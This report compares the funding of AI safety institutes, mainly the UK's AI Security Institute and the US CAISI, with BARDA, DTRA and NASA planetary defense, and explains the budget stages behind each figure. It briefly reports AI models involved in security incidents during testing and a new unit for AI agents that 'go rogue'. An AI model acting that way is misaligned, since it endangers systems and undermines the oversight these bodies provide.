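# Budgets and staff of AI safety institutes compared with biodefense and planetary defense agencies

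## The agencies and the budget terms needed to compare them

Since late 2023, several governments have set up bodies to test the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems and study how they might cause serious harm. The United States has paid for much longer to protect against other rare but potentially very large disasters, namely attacks or outbreaks involving biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear agents, and asteroid or comet impacts. This report compares government funding for the AI bodies with US funding for protection against these other disasters.

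This comparison mostly covers five bodies. The UK's AI Security Institute and its US counterpart test AI systems. The older US programmes are the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency and NASA's planetary defense programme. Their figures come from different documents and different stages of the budget process, so dividing one agency's budget request by another's enacted budget gives a ratio that means very little.

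### The two AI testing bodies

The UK government launched the AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2023, at the time of its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, out of a taskforce it had set up that April. The institute says its staff test leading AI systems before and after release, brief policymakers in Britain and allied countries, and carry out and fund research. They study how far AI systems can help with cyber attacks, whether companies' safeguards work, how reliably the systems behave as intended, and how people could keep control of systems that did not. It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, when the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, changed "Safety" to "Security" to mark a focus on weapons, cyber attacks and crime.

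AISI belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) until July 2026, when the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, dissolved the department and moved the institute to a new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The move did not require an Act of Parliament, because no Act had created the institute. AISI is a team inside a government department, and its budget is part of that department's budget.

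The Biden administration created the American counterpart, the US AI Safety Institute, in the same month, November 2023. It put the institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced plans to turn the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), still within NIST (NIST, 2025).

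On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in websites, reports and policy documents (full text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*). By 12 October the centre had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The order does not apply to statutes, and agencies need not alter old contracts and grants, so anyone tracing the centre's money has to search for all three names. CAISI is still the most useful, since the main budget papers for 2026 predate the change.

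According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre makes voluntary agreements with AI developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, mainly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also checks foreign AI systems for backdoors, tracks international competition, helps industry write voluntary standards, and represents the US abroad against regulation the government considers burdensome, so not all of its work is safety work in the ordinary sense.

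The Commerce Department, not Congress, created CAISI, and the centre's place in government has since become less clear. CNA, relaying a report by the news website The Information, wrote on 12 October that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November, cited two unnamed former officials who said that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story added that the centre had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research, although NIST's news list includes guidance on responding to incidents in AI training and evaluation that the centre issued under its new name. The reporting lines matter more for a budget comparison, because if people move to the White House while their salaries stay at NIST,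 or the other way round, CAISI's budget will no longer match the group of people doing its work.

Canada's AI safety institute, founded in November 2024, also uses the abbreviation CAISI. A "CAISI budget" given in Canadian dollars or spread over five years is the Canadian institute's.

### The three older programmes

The Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA) pays companies to develop vaccines, drugs and diagnostic tests for biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear threats, pandemic influenza and newly emerging diseases. Many of these products have almost no ordinary customers. Hospitals, for example, do not buy anthrax treatments in bulk in case of an attack. BARDA therefore funds the expensive late stages of development, and a linked fund, Project BioShield, buys finished or nearly finished products for the national stockpile. Congress established BARDA in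 the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act of December 2006. It is part of the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR) in the US health department.

The Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA) counters weapons of mass destruction. Its staff help partner countries secure or destroy dangerous materials, support arms-control inspections, fund research on detecting and surviving nuclear, chemical and biological attack, and advise military commanders. The Defense Department formed the agency in October 1998 by merging several older offices. It used an internal directive, under a general legal power to create defense agencies, so DTRA has no founding statute. However, Acts of Congress authorize some of its programmes, including Cooperative Threat Reduction, which began in 1991 as an effort to secure Soviet weapons.

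NASA's planetary defense programme finds and tracks asteroids and comets that come near Earth, and works on ways to deflect them. In September 2022 its DART spacecraft struck the small asteroid Dimorphos and measurably changed its orbit. NASA has run an organised search since 1998, and in January 2016 it opened a Planetary Defense Coordination Office inside its planetary science division. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90 per cent of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres across within 15 years, a deadline NASA missed. In 2022 Congress required NASA to keep the coordination office. The programme's money comes from a single line in NASA's planetary science budget, called planetary defense.

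A minister or cabinet secretary cannot lawfully abolish, on their own authority, an agency that the legislature established. This protects BARDA, which was created by statute, but not AISI or CAISI. The statute does not fund BARDA, though, because funding in the US requires a separate law, normally a new one every year.

### One programme's path through the US budget

A US fiscal year (FY) runs from 1 October to 30 September and is named after the calendar year in which it ends, so FY2027 began on 1 October 2026. Suppose that a federal agency had $80m in FY2026 for a programme against some hazard and wants $100m for it in FY2027.

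The agency sends its bid to the Office of Management and Budget, which is part of the White House. The office raises or trims the bid and puts the result in the president's budget *request*, due in early February, eight months before the fiscal year starts. The imaginary programme appears in it at $100m. This figure is easy to find because agencies publish long documents to defend it. It isn't binding, and Congress often rejects both the increases and the cuts that a president proposes.

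An *authorization* is a law that permits a programme, sets its rules and may name a sum for it, but does not give the agency money to spend. The annual defence policy bill is a familiar example. The Rio Times' *Outgoing US Congress Faces Dec. 11 Shutdown* (2026) puts its versions at about $1.14 trillion. The law firm Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026) gives a total of $1.072 trillion for the Senate committee's separate Defense spending bill. Only the spending bill would supply money. The gap between the totals is not a shortfall, because the bills cover slightly different activities. Congress can also fund an agency without a current authorization, as it did for BARDA after the agency's authorization of funds expired in September 2023.

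Funding starts with the House and Senate appropriations committees, which each write twelve annual spending bills. The Commerce-Justice-Science bill funds CAISI and NASA, the Labor-HHS-Education bill funds BARDA, and the Defense bill funds DTRA. A *committee bill* is a negotiating position. For example, the House committee might offer an imaginary programme $70m and the Senate committee $95m.

Gaps of that size are plausible. The Vanguard USA (2026) gathered figures for military construction and family housing, mostly from the Congressional Research Service. The FY2026 law provided $19.737bn. For FY2027 the administration requested $28.566bn, the House passed $19.200bn, and the Senate committee proposed $28.6bn. Compared with FY2026, the request is an increase of about 45 per cent, while the House bill is a cut of nearly 3 per cent.

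When both chambers agree on a text and the president signs it, it becomes an *appropriation*. If the programme gets $85m, that sum is its *budget authority*, the legal power to commit the government to payments. The law usually sets a sum for a whole account, such as NASA's science account, and an accompanying statement divides it among programmes. Agencies normally follow the statement, though it lacks the full force of law. A small programme's "appropriation" may therefore come from that statement, or from the agency's own later division of its account.

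Congress can also provide money outside the twelve bills, through supplemental appropriations after an emergency or through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain budget laws by simple majority. According to Akin, the Senate's Defense bill moves $69bn from reconciliation into the regular budget, which would look like growth to someone who saw only the regular budget.

### The stopgap now in force

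Congress rarely finishes the spending bills by 1 October. When it misses that date, it passes a *continuing resolution*, which keeps agencies running at existing funding levels while negotiations continue (Trapnell, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, 2026). The House approved the current one on 1 September (ABC News, *House passes funding bill, avoiding shutdown ahead of midterm elections*, 2026), and Trump signed it the next day. It lasts until 11 December 2026.

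Under this law the imaginary programme gets about $15.8m for the 72 days from 1 October to 11 December, which is 72/365 of last year's $80m. Continuing resolutions also generally bar agencies from starting new activities, which hurts a young and growing programme more than an old one of constant size. Congress can write in exceptions, which budget officials call *anomalies*. Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) lists some that the White House wants in the next stopgap, including $2bn more for Artemis, NASA's Moon programme.

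No FY2027 spending bill was law by 30 November. The House had passed three of the twelve and the Senate none, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline*, although the Senate committee had released the text of all twelve earlier that month. The stopgap was still in place on 3 December. The White House wanted to extend it to 31 March, and The Business Times' *Shutdown talks pick up as Democrats press to limit military action* reported that negotiators were closing in on an extension into late March. Some Democrats preferred February because their party takes control of both chambers in January. *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) reported that the Senate majority leader, John Thune, took a procedural step on 3 December towards a single bill combining the stopgap with the defence policy bill. Limits on the war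 in Iran were the main obstacle.

An extension to 31 March would bring the imaginary programme's total to about $39.9m, half a year's funding at the old rate, regardless of what the committees had proposed. The same applies to the real agencies. Until Congress passes full-year bills, an FY2027 figure for CAISI, BARDA, DTRA or planetary defense is a request, a committee's proposal or last year's rate carried forward, and it needs a label showing which.

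### From appropriation to payment

If the $85m becomes law, the agency can hire people, sign contracts and award grants. Each legally binding promise to pay is an *obligation*. Congress sets how long the agency can use the money to make new obligations. Defense operating funds are usually available for one year and defense research funds for two, while some civilian funds never expire. If the $85m were available for two years, the agency might obligate $70m in FY2027 and the other $15m in FY2028.

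An *outlay* is the payment itself. Contractors bill as the work goes on, so outlays in FY2027 might be only $30m, with the rest following over several years. Published figures for the programme in a single year could therefore range from $30m to $120m, each accurate for some stage of the budget.

Much of an agency's budget may be *pass-through spending*, money it gives to contractors or grantees instead of spending on its own staff and work, as BARDA mostly does. Two agencies with the same $85m budget can therefore differ greatly in staff size, with one employing a few dozen people to manage contracts and the other several hundred to run its own laboratories.

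### Which figure to compare

The enacted appropriation for FY2026 is the best common measure for the US bodies. Congress passed the spending bills covering all four in January and February 2026, so the figures are settled. An appropriation records what the government decided to provide for that year, whereas a request records only what the president wanted. Outlays reflect decisions from several earlier years, so they may barely change when Congress doubles a programme's funding and may continue after Congress closes a programme. Obligations are closer to real activity, but they vary with the dates on which large contracts are signed.

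Agencies do not always spend the money appropriated to them. In a "pocket rescission," the president asks Congress to cancel funds so late in the fiscal year that they expire before Congress has to answer. The Democrats in line to lead both appropriations committees consider the practice illegal, and Akin expects them to demand limits on it. An appropriation is therefore better read as the amount an agency was entitled to commit. Where obligations turn out much lower, the obligation figure should appear beside the appropriation.

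Britain's budget sequence differs from the American one. The Treasury sets departments' budgets for several years at a time in a *Spending Review*; the review of June 2025 fixed day-to-day budgets up to 2028–29. Each year, departments submit a *Main Estimate* asking Parliament for legal authority to spend, which Parliament approves in an Act, usually in July. A *Supplementary Estimate* adjusts the sums late in the financial year. *Outturn* is what a department actually spent, as reported in its annual accounts.

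| US term | Nearest UK term | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Main Estimate, as the department submits it | Parliament almost never changes an Estimate; Congress routinely rewrites a request |
| Appropriation | Main Estimate, once Parliament has approved it | The UK vote covers a department's broad totals |
| Later years' projections in the request | Spending Review allocation | Departments can plan around the UK figure |
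| Obligations and outlays | Outturn | Outturn mostly counts costs when they arise, not when cash moves |

AISI has no Estimate of its own, so its closest equivalent to an appropriation is the allocation from its parent department, which can be checked against outturn where the government has published it. The UK financial year runs from April to March, so US FY2026 falls half in the UK's 2025–26 and half in its 2026–27. The July 2026 reorganisation came a third of the way into 2026–27, so part of AISI's money for that year will probably appear in the accounts of a department that no longer exists.

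## The budgets of the UK institute and of institutes outside the United States

AISI had a budget of £66m for the financial year 2025–26, and in October 2025 the government planned to give it £60m in each of the next four years. Both figures come from lists of research budgets. The headings in the Estimates that Parliament approves are too broad to show the institute's budget separately.

### Looking for AISI in its department's accounts

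In the memorandum accompanying its Main Estimate for 2026–27, DSIT (2026) asked Parliament for £917.8m of day-to-day spending and £15.2bn of capital spending. It grouped AI with broadband, the communications regulator Ofcom and the data protection regulator under the heading "Support for the Digital, Broadcasting and Media Sectors", which came to £147.8m of day-to-day and £451.1m of capital spending. Even if all of AISI's planned £60m fell under this heading, the institute would make up only a tenth of the total, and a reader could not tell a cut to AISI from a change in Ofcom's funding.

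The memorandum also breaks down capital spending by organisation, with rows as small as £0.5m, but it has no row for AISI. By elimination, AISI's money is probably in "Other costs", a £1,207m row that also covers the government's quantum technology and life sciences offices.

Most of AISI's salaries are probably in the capital budget rather than the day-to-day budget. UK government accounts treat research and development (R&D), including researchers' pay as well as equipment, as capital spending, on the reasoning that its results last beyond the year. Even the UK Space Agency's corporate staff costs counted as capital until the agency merged into DSIT in April 2026.

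DSIT's separate lists of R&D allocations are much more useful because they include a line for AISI. For 2025–26, DSIT allocated £66m to the institute out of an R&D budget of £13.9bn. On 30 October 2025, DSIT (2025) published plans running to 2029–30, in which AISI's line was the smallest of nine.

### The series since 2023

The institute's funding began with its predecessor, the Foundation Model Taskforce, for which the government announced a single sum of £100m in start-up money in April 2023. Ministers wanted the taskforce to build up British AI capability and help public services adopt the technology, as well as test AI for safety.

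When it launched the institute, the government promised to keep annual funding at the taskforce's 2024–25 level for the rest of the decade, provided the institute could show that it still needed the money. The promise did not include an amount, and the £100m announced earlier was a one-off total, so the two statements do not establish a budget of £100m a year.

| Financial year | Amount | Kind of figure |
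|---|---|---|
| April 2023 announcement | £100m | One-off start-up money for the taskforce |
| 2023–24 and 2024–25 | Missing | DSIT's plan starts in 2025–26 |
| 2025–26 | £66m | Allocation |
| 2026–27 | £60m | Planned allocation |
| 2027–28 | £60m | Planned allocation |
| 2028–29 | £60m | Planned allocation |
| 2029–30 | £60m | Planned allocation |
| October 2026 announcement | £120m | Addition to the plan, years unclear |

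In a footnote to the October 2025 plan, DSIT said AISI's allocation reflects "planned activity to maintain current operations". However, the allocation falls by £6m, or 9 per cent, between 2025–26 and 2026–27, and DSIT did not explain there how the institute would do the same work with less money. The 2025–26 allocation may have included some one-off costs.

The allocation then stays at £60m for four years, the only line in the plan that doesn't change over that period. With inflation at 2 per cent, £60m in 2029–30 would buy what about £56.5m buys in 2026–27. The budget of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds high-risk research, rises from £184m in 2025–26 to £400m in 2029–30.

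Other announcements give the same money as a total of £240m, the sum of the four £60m payments in the October plan. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported that the June 2025 review had set aside £2bn for the government's AI action plan, including £240m for AISI. DSIT's *£55 billion R&D funding boost to unlock UK breakthroughs* repeated the £240m when the department confirmed its research allocations. Adding the announcements together would therefore count the money more than once. The yearly amount went down from the earlier £66m, although comparing that figure with the £240m total could make it look as if funding had nearly quadrupled.

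DSIT warned that its planned figures are a guide and may differ from its actual spending. It has left itself room to move money between years, reallocate underspends and reduce investment in programmes that are not delivering. The later breakdown does not list AISI by name, but the figures for other bodies give some idea of how much the plans change. Between October 2025 and the Main Estimate memorandum of May 2026, the Met Office's figure for 2026–27 rose from £327m to £344.9m (about 5 per cent), and that of the National Measurement System, which maintains the UK's measurement standards, rose from £131m to £136.6m (about 4 per cent). The figures for the UK Space Agency and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency did not change. A 5 per cent revision to AISI's £60m would be £3m, which is too small to alter any comparison in this report.

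### The extra £120m

On 24 October 2026, four days before the Budget, the chancellor, John Healey, promised AISI £120m on top of this plan (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). The money would pay for testing new AI systems, researching their capabilities and risks, and developing technical standards.

*Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, an AFP story in The Straits Times, linked the announcement to growing concern after OpenAI and Anthropic models were involved in security incidents during testing. Two days earlier, governments and companies had shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language.

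"Additional" most naturally means on top of the £60m a year. DSIT's memorandum in May recorded no new Treasury money since the 2025 Spending Review, so the October 2025 plan was still the baseline then. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) also describes the AI security money as new, while noting that the government had repackaged existing money for quantum technology. techUK, the technology industry's trade association, had asked for a larger AISI budget and had reason to welcome the award, but its judgement is more credible because it identified existing money elsewhere in the package.

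The Treasury's line on AISI gives the total but not the years it covers, and so do the summaries by techUK and in Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). Any annual figure therefore depends on an assumption about the years. The table spreads the total evenly over two possible periods, both ending in 2029–30, the last year of AISI's existing plan.

| £m | 2026–27 | 2027–28 | 2028–29 | 2029–30 | Total |
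|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 plan | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 240 |
| With £120m spread over four years | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 360 |
| With £120m spread over three years | 60 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 360 |

The three-year version seems more plausible, because under the four-year one AISI would have to spend an extra £30m, half a normal year's budget, in the roughly five months between late October 2026 and the end of March 2027. The government could also spend the money faster. If it all went into 2027–28 and 2028–29, AISI would have £120m in each of those years and then drop back to £60m. HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) refers to a 10 Year Plan and another spending review still to come, which could change the later years. Any official yearly profile should replace the two lower rows.

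The comparison with US agencies uses US fiscal year 2026 as its base year. Half of that year falls in the UK's 2025–26 and half in 2026–27, so AISI's figure is half of £66m plus half of £60m, or £63m. The extra money doesn't change this figure, because the chancellor announced it more than three weeks after fiscal year 2026 ended, and it belongs to later years however it is divided among them.

Press coverage also reports AISI's £120m alongside awards that are not part of its budget. techUK's total of more than £415m for AI security also includes a cyber defence programme, a centre for finding software vulnerabilities, and a biosecurity initiative with a new AI Biosecurity Lab. Professional Security listed a further £40m for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents in which AI agents go rogue. The unit's work is close to AISI's research on keeping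 control of AI systems, but the Budget lists it separately, so adding its £40m to AISI's £120m would overstate the institute's increase by a third.

### Plan and outturn

DSIT (2026) published its annual report for 2025–26 on 14 July 2026. In its opening pages Emran Mian, the department's most senior official, wrote that AISI had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, reached access agreements with the major developers and published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*. He gave no figure for AISI's spending, so his account doesn't show whether the institute spent its £66m.

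Departmental accounts compare actual spending with the Estimate heading by heading. The Estimate groups AI with Ofcom and broadband, so total spending under that heading could match the plan even if AISI spent well above or below its allocation. Figures for DSIT's internal groups would not help much either, because the department reorganised them on 1 April 2026 and replaced its Artificial Intelligence group with one for "Emerging Technology and AI".

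The move out of DSIT in July 2026 will make spending in 2026–27 even harder to trace. On 4 September, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, addressed the AI minister at both the Cabinet Office and a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). AISI-related costs since the move could appear in either department's accounts.

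Transfers like this can also change how spending is classified without changing the work. When DSIT absorbed the UK Space Agency and Building Digital UK, which runs its broadband programmes, £18.9m of their central costs moved into the department's administration budget. Administration spending appeared to grow, but the costs had previously been recorded under other headings. AISI could likewise appear to shrink or grow if its new department classifies its managers or office costs differently.

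The £66m is therefore best treated as an allocation with no matching figure for actual spending, so it doesn't show whether the institute spent its full budget.

### What AISI's own budget pays for

AISI spends its budget on staff, computing and grants. Unlike agencies that mostly contract work out, it does much of its work itself. Its researchers and engineers build tests, run them on AI models and write up the results, so salaries are a large cost, though probably not the only large one. A hundred technical specialists costing £150,000 each a year, including pensions and employer taxes, would take up £15m, less than a quarter of the 2025–26 budget. Managers, policy staff and other employees would add to that.

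Testing AI models also takes a lot of computing. AISI often runs models thousands of times on the same set of tasks, and it needs secure machines for work on dangerous capabilities. Some of this is paid access to companies' models or rented cloud computing. The government has also promised AISI priority use of the AI Research Resource, a set of national supercomputers that includes Isambard-AI in Bristol and has its own budget. In the May memorandum, DSIT reported a £150.3m rise in capital spending for its Digital Economy Unit, mainly for expanding the AI Research Resource and for the Sovereign AI programme, which invests in British AI companies. If AISI uses these machines without paying the full cost, its £60m a year understates its resources.

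AISI runs or has run three main grant funds:

- The Systemic Safety Grants programme, which the government announced in May 2024 with £8.5m, supports research on how society can cope with AI risks, such as fraud or failures in critical services. The first round offered £4m, with up to £200,000 for each project.
- The Challenge Fund, which opened in 2025, has £5m for research on urgent problems in AI safety and security, also with grants of up to £200,000.
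- The Alignment Project, which the government launched in July 2025 with £15m, pays for research on making AI systems reliably follow their developers' intentions, with grants of up to £1m. By February 2026 the fund had grown to about £27m, including £5.6m from OpenAI.

The grant programmes' starting totals add up to £28.5m. If AISI had paid all of it over three years, the grants would cost £9.5m a year, roughly a seventh of its 2025–26 budget. The true share is uncertain, since the funds cover different periods and some of the money came from others. UK Research and Innovation, the main public research funder, was a partner in the systemic safety programme. The Alignment Project's partners include Amazon Web Services, which offered computing credits, and Canada's AI safety institute. A comparison that treats the whole Alignment Project fund as British spending and also includes the Canadian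 institute's full budget would count the Canadian contribution twice.

AISI's budget line may also exclude some overheads. DSIT put its corporate functions and running costs under a separate Estimate heading, with £322.9m of day-to-day spending in 2026–27. A team inside a department can use the department's lawyers, recruiters, buildings and IT, and may not pay for them from its own allocation. An independent agency has to cover these costs itself, so its budget will look larger than AISI's for the same amount of work.

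### Institutes in other countries

The UK is unusual in giving its institute an annual budget line over several years. Other governments tend to publish a funding total at launch or place the institute inside an existing organisation. The figures below date from the bodies' founding or early funding announcements between 2022 and 2025, and later budgets may differ.

| Body | Published figure | Period and status | Remit |
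|---|---|---|---|
| EU: AI Office | About €46.5m | Start-up money, **not an annual budget** | Supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act; also supports AI research and adoption |
| Canada: Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50m | **Multi-year total**, five years from 2024–25 | Research on risks from advanced AI, testing and guidance |
| Japan: AI Safety Institute | **Missing** | Inside a public IT agency | Evaluation methods, safety guidance and international coordination |
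| South Korea: AI Safety Institute | **Missing** | Inside a public research laboratory | Research on AI risks, evaluation and safety policy |
| Singapore: AI Safety Institute | S$50m for its host centre | **Multi-year total**, set in 2022 before the centre became the institute | Testing, safe model design and research on assurance |
| Australia: AI Safety Institute | A$29.9m | **Launch total**, no yearly split | Monitors and tests advanced AI and advises regulators |
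| France: INESIA | **Missing** | Network of existing bodies | Evaluation, security research and support for regulation |

The Canadian institute's C$50m over five years averages C$10m a year, although a new body normally spends less at the start. The government gave about C$27m to a research programme run by CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation that funds scientists across many institutions. If all of that comes from the C$50m, more than half of the institute's money goes to outside researchers, and the part of the institute inside government has about C$23m for the five years.

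The EU's AI Office, unlike the others, is a regulator. It belongs to the European Commission's digital department and can ask AI companies for information, evaluate their models and seek fines. When it was created in 2024, only one of its five units had AI safety as its main subject. Others worked on research, innovation and beneficial uses of AI. The office's €46.5m came largely from existing EU programmes, and an annual figure calculated from it would mean little. Contracts also complicate comparisons. In 2025 the Commission invited bids worth about €9m for outside help with testing models and assessing risks, from chemical and biological weapons to loss of control. This work is similar to AISI's, but companies and research groups do much of it.

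Singapore's S$50m was for the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, which works on privacy, data sharing and other technologies that help people trust digital systems. In 2024 the government designated the centre as Singapore's AI safety institute. Some of the S$50m therefore paid for work that had little to do with advanced AI, and some was probably spent before the designation.

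In November 2025, Australia announced that its institute would open in early 2026 within its industry department. The A$29.9m covers both setting up and running the institute, so it isn't directly comparable to AISI's yearly budget of £60m. If the money lasted four years, the average would be about A$7.5m a year.

### Institutes without a budget of their own

France's institute for the evaluation and security of AI (INESIA) is the clearest example of an institute that is a network of existing bodies. The government formed it in January 2025, without creating a new legal entity, from the national cybersecurity agency, the computer science institute Inria, the national measurement and testing laboratory, and a government team that gives regulators technical help with digital platforms. The prime minister's defence and security secretariat and the economy ministry steer the network.

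This choice largely explains the missing figure. To have its own budget, a public body usually needs either a legal identity with its own accounts or a line in its parent's budget, and INESIA began with neither. When an Inria researcher tests a language model for INESIA, Inria pays the salary from its ordinary state grant and records the cost as research. If ten researchers who each cost €100,000 a year spent half their time on such work, the testing would cost €500,000 a year, but no budget document would need to list it under INESIA's name.

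A government can announce a network quickly, without a new law or a long argument about where the money will come from, and it can use existing experts and laboratories. A testing laboratory and a cybersecurity agency also bring different skills that a new institute would take years to hire for. But each member has its own priorities. If Inria needs its researchers for something else, the network may lose capacity without any visible cut, because it has no separate budget.

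Japan and South Korea each have a dedicated, funded team, but the money passes through a public body with many other responsibilities. Japan's institute has its secretariat inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, which also works on cybersecurity and runs professional IT exams. Several ministries and research institutes take part in the institute's work. South Korea's institute is part of the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a large public laboratory, and works with a consortium of companies and universities. India's institute, announced in January 2025, spreads the work further through a "hub and spoke" arrangement in which universities and research organisations carry out projects.

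Entering these institutes as zero in a comparison would be misleading, since their members do real work. Using the host's entire budget would overstate their spending by much more, because it would count Japan's IT exams and South Korea's telecommunications research as AI safety. A reasonable estimate would need to start with the people involved and the share of their time they spend on AI testing, then add the computing and contracts their employers pay for.

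## The budget of the US centre

CAISI had about $10m for FY2026. Congress set that sum as a maximum in a statement accompanying the appropriations act, but NIST puts the centre's budget at $11m. The larger amounts in press coverage, up to $100m a year, are proposals for later years or totals for all of NIST's AI work.

### A figure outside the act

The act that funds NIST for FY2026 (H.R. 6938, Congressional Record, 2026) provides $1,249.2m for NIST's research account, Scientific and Technical Research and Services. The act has no line for CAISI.

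The centre's figure is in the accompanying joint explanatory statement, quoted in *FY26 Appropriations*, an analysis by the budget news service Federal Budget IQ. NIST must spend "no less than $55,000,000" on AI research and measurement science, of which "up to $10,000,000" is for expanding that work through CAISI.

NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* breaks down the FY2026 money further. In the table below, each row is part of the row above it.

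| Level | FY2026 amount | Where the figure appears |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's research account | $1,249.2m | Appropriations act |
| Critical and emerging technologies | $203.4m | NIST's budget tables |
| Artificial intelligence | $56.0m | NIST's budget tables; Congress set a minimum of $55m |
| CAISI | $11m | One sentence of NIST's text; Congress set a maximum of $10m |

About a third of the research account, $405.3m, goes to projects that members of Congress chose individually. Excluding those projects, NIST's laboratory programmes have $843.9m, of which CAISI's $10m is 1.2 per cent.

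### What "no less than" and "up to" mean

The $55m is the minimum for all of NIST's AI work, including CAISI, and the $10m is the maximum for CAISI. NIST could comply with both by giving CAISI $2m and its other AI teams $53m. Congress therefore allowed NIST to spend up to $10m on CAISI but did not guarantee CAISI that amount.

The floor adds no money to NIST's account either. To spend $65m on AI, NIST would have to take the extra $10m from other research, such as quantum technology or basic measurement.

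NIST has some legal freedom to depart from these figures. In *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993), the Indian Health Service had ended a programme for disabled children that Congress had discussed in committee reports but never named in an appropriations act. The Supreme Court held unanimously that courts could not review the decision, because an agency with a lump sum may choose how to divide it within the limits of the statute. A lawsuit against NIST for giving CAISI too little would probably fail on the same grounds.

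The political limits are tighter. According to Federal Budget IQ, Congress directed every agency in the bill to follow the statement, to send the committees a spending plan within 45 days, and to get their approval before cutting a listed programme or moving its money elsewhere. An agency that ignores the committees has to ask them for money again the next year. The Senate committee's *Explanatory Statement for Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education*, which covers a different FY2027 bill, treats any item with a dollar amount, in an act or in the accompanying reports and statements, as a separate programme.

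These rules protect a minimum much better than an "up to" amount. If NIST spent $50m on AI, the committees could point to a breach of the $55m minimum. If it spent $6m on CAISI, they would have much less to complain about, because $6m is within "up to $10m".

### The series since FY2024

Congress first funded the centre, under its original name, in FY2024, when that year's statement allowed up to $10m to establish it. For FY2025, Congress passed a full-year continuing resolution instead of a regular spending bill for NIST. The resolution kept most accounts in the Commerce-Justice-Science bill at their FY2024 level, as the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2026 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* explains. The $10m for FY2025 in the table below is therefore an inference from the FY2024 ceiling and does not record a new decision about CAISI.

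The totals for NIST's laboratories come from *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), slides that the agency's budget and policy directors presented in March.

| Fiscal year | Congress's figure for CAISI | NIST's figure for CAISI | NIST's AI line | NIST's laboratory programmes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Up to $10m | **Missing** | **Missing** | $857.2m |
| 2025 | $10m carried forward | **Missing** | $51.0m | $857.2m |
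| 2026 | Up to $10m | $11m | $56.0m | $843.9m |

The ceiling has not moved in three years. At 3 per cent inflation, $10m in FY2026 would buy what about $9.4m bought in FY2024.

The AI line grew by $5m between FY2025 and FY2026 while NIST's laboratory budget fell by $13.3m, so the agency had to fund the increase by cutting elsewhere. In the March slides, Gates and Szakal listed the areas NIST would protect, including critical and emerging technologies, and said the other mission areas would absorb the reduction.

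These are all sums that Congress or NIST set aside, and actual commitments can be quite different. In FY2025, NIST obligated $38.2m of the $51.0m in its AI line, or 75 per cent. For FY2026 it planned to obligate $70.0m, $14.0m more than that year's appropriation. NIST can carry research money from one year into the next, and the research account as a whole brought $81.0m forward from FY2025, so the FY2026 plan probably includes AI money left over from earlier years.

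NIST reports obligations only for the whole AI line, so it isn't clear how much CAISI contributed to the FY2025 delay. If the centre lagged at the same rate as the rest, it would have committed about $7.5m of its $10m that year and had more than $10m available in FY2026. This is only an illustration, because a new centre may well spend more slowly than established laboratories, or NIST may have given it priority.

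### Why NIST starts from $11m

In its budget submission, NIST refers to CAISI's "existing base of $11 million", which is $1 million more than the maximum Congress set, and gives no reason for the difference.

The AI line also differs by $1m, with $56.0m in NIST's tables and a minimum of $55m in the statement. Subtracting CAISI's funding leaves $45m for NIST's other AI work in both cases ($56m less $11m, and $55m less $10m). This suggests that the extra $1m in the AI line is the extra $1m for CAISI, and that NIST added it to Congress's figures.

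NIST could do this and still meet the floor, since "no less than $55m" permits $56m. The ceiling is harder to reconcile with an $11m budget. NIST may read "up to $10m" as a limit on the new money for expanding its AI work through CAISI, and pay some of the centre's existing costs separately. Or the $11m may come from the spending plan that NIST had to prepare after the act passed, which the March slides show under review within the executive branch. Rounding is less likely, because it would have to produce the same $1m error in two different figures.

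This report uses $10m for FY2026 because it is Congress's figure and the closest to an appropriation. NIST's $11m is a reasonable alternative, and using it would change any ratio involving CAISI by about a tenth. Mistaking the whole AI budget line for the centre's budget would cause a much larger error.

### The FY2027 request

The administration wants to more than double CAISI's budget in FY2027. Its formal submission adds $16m to the $11m base, for a total of $27m. However, the June 2026 edition of *NIST Budget Update*, by Gates and Szakal, gives a rise from $11.0m to $28.0m.

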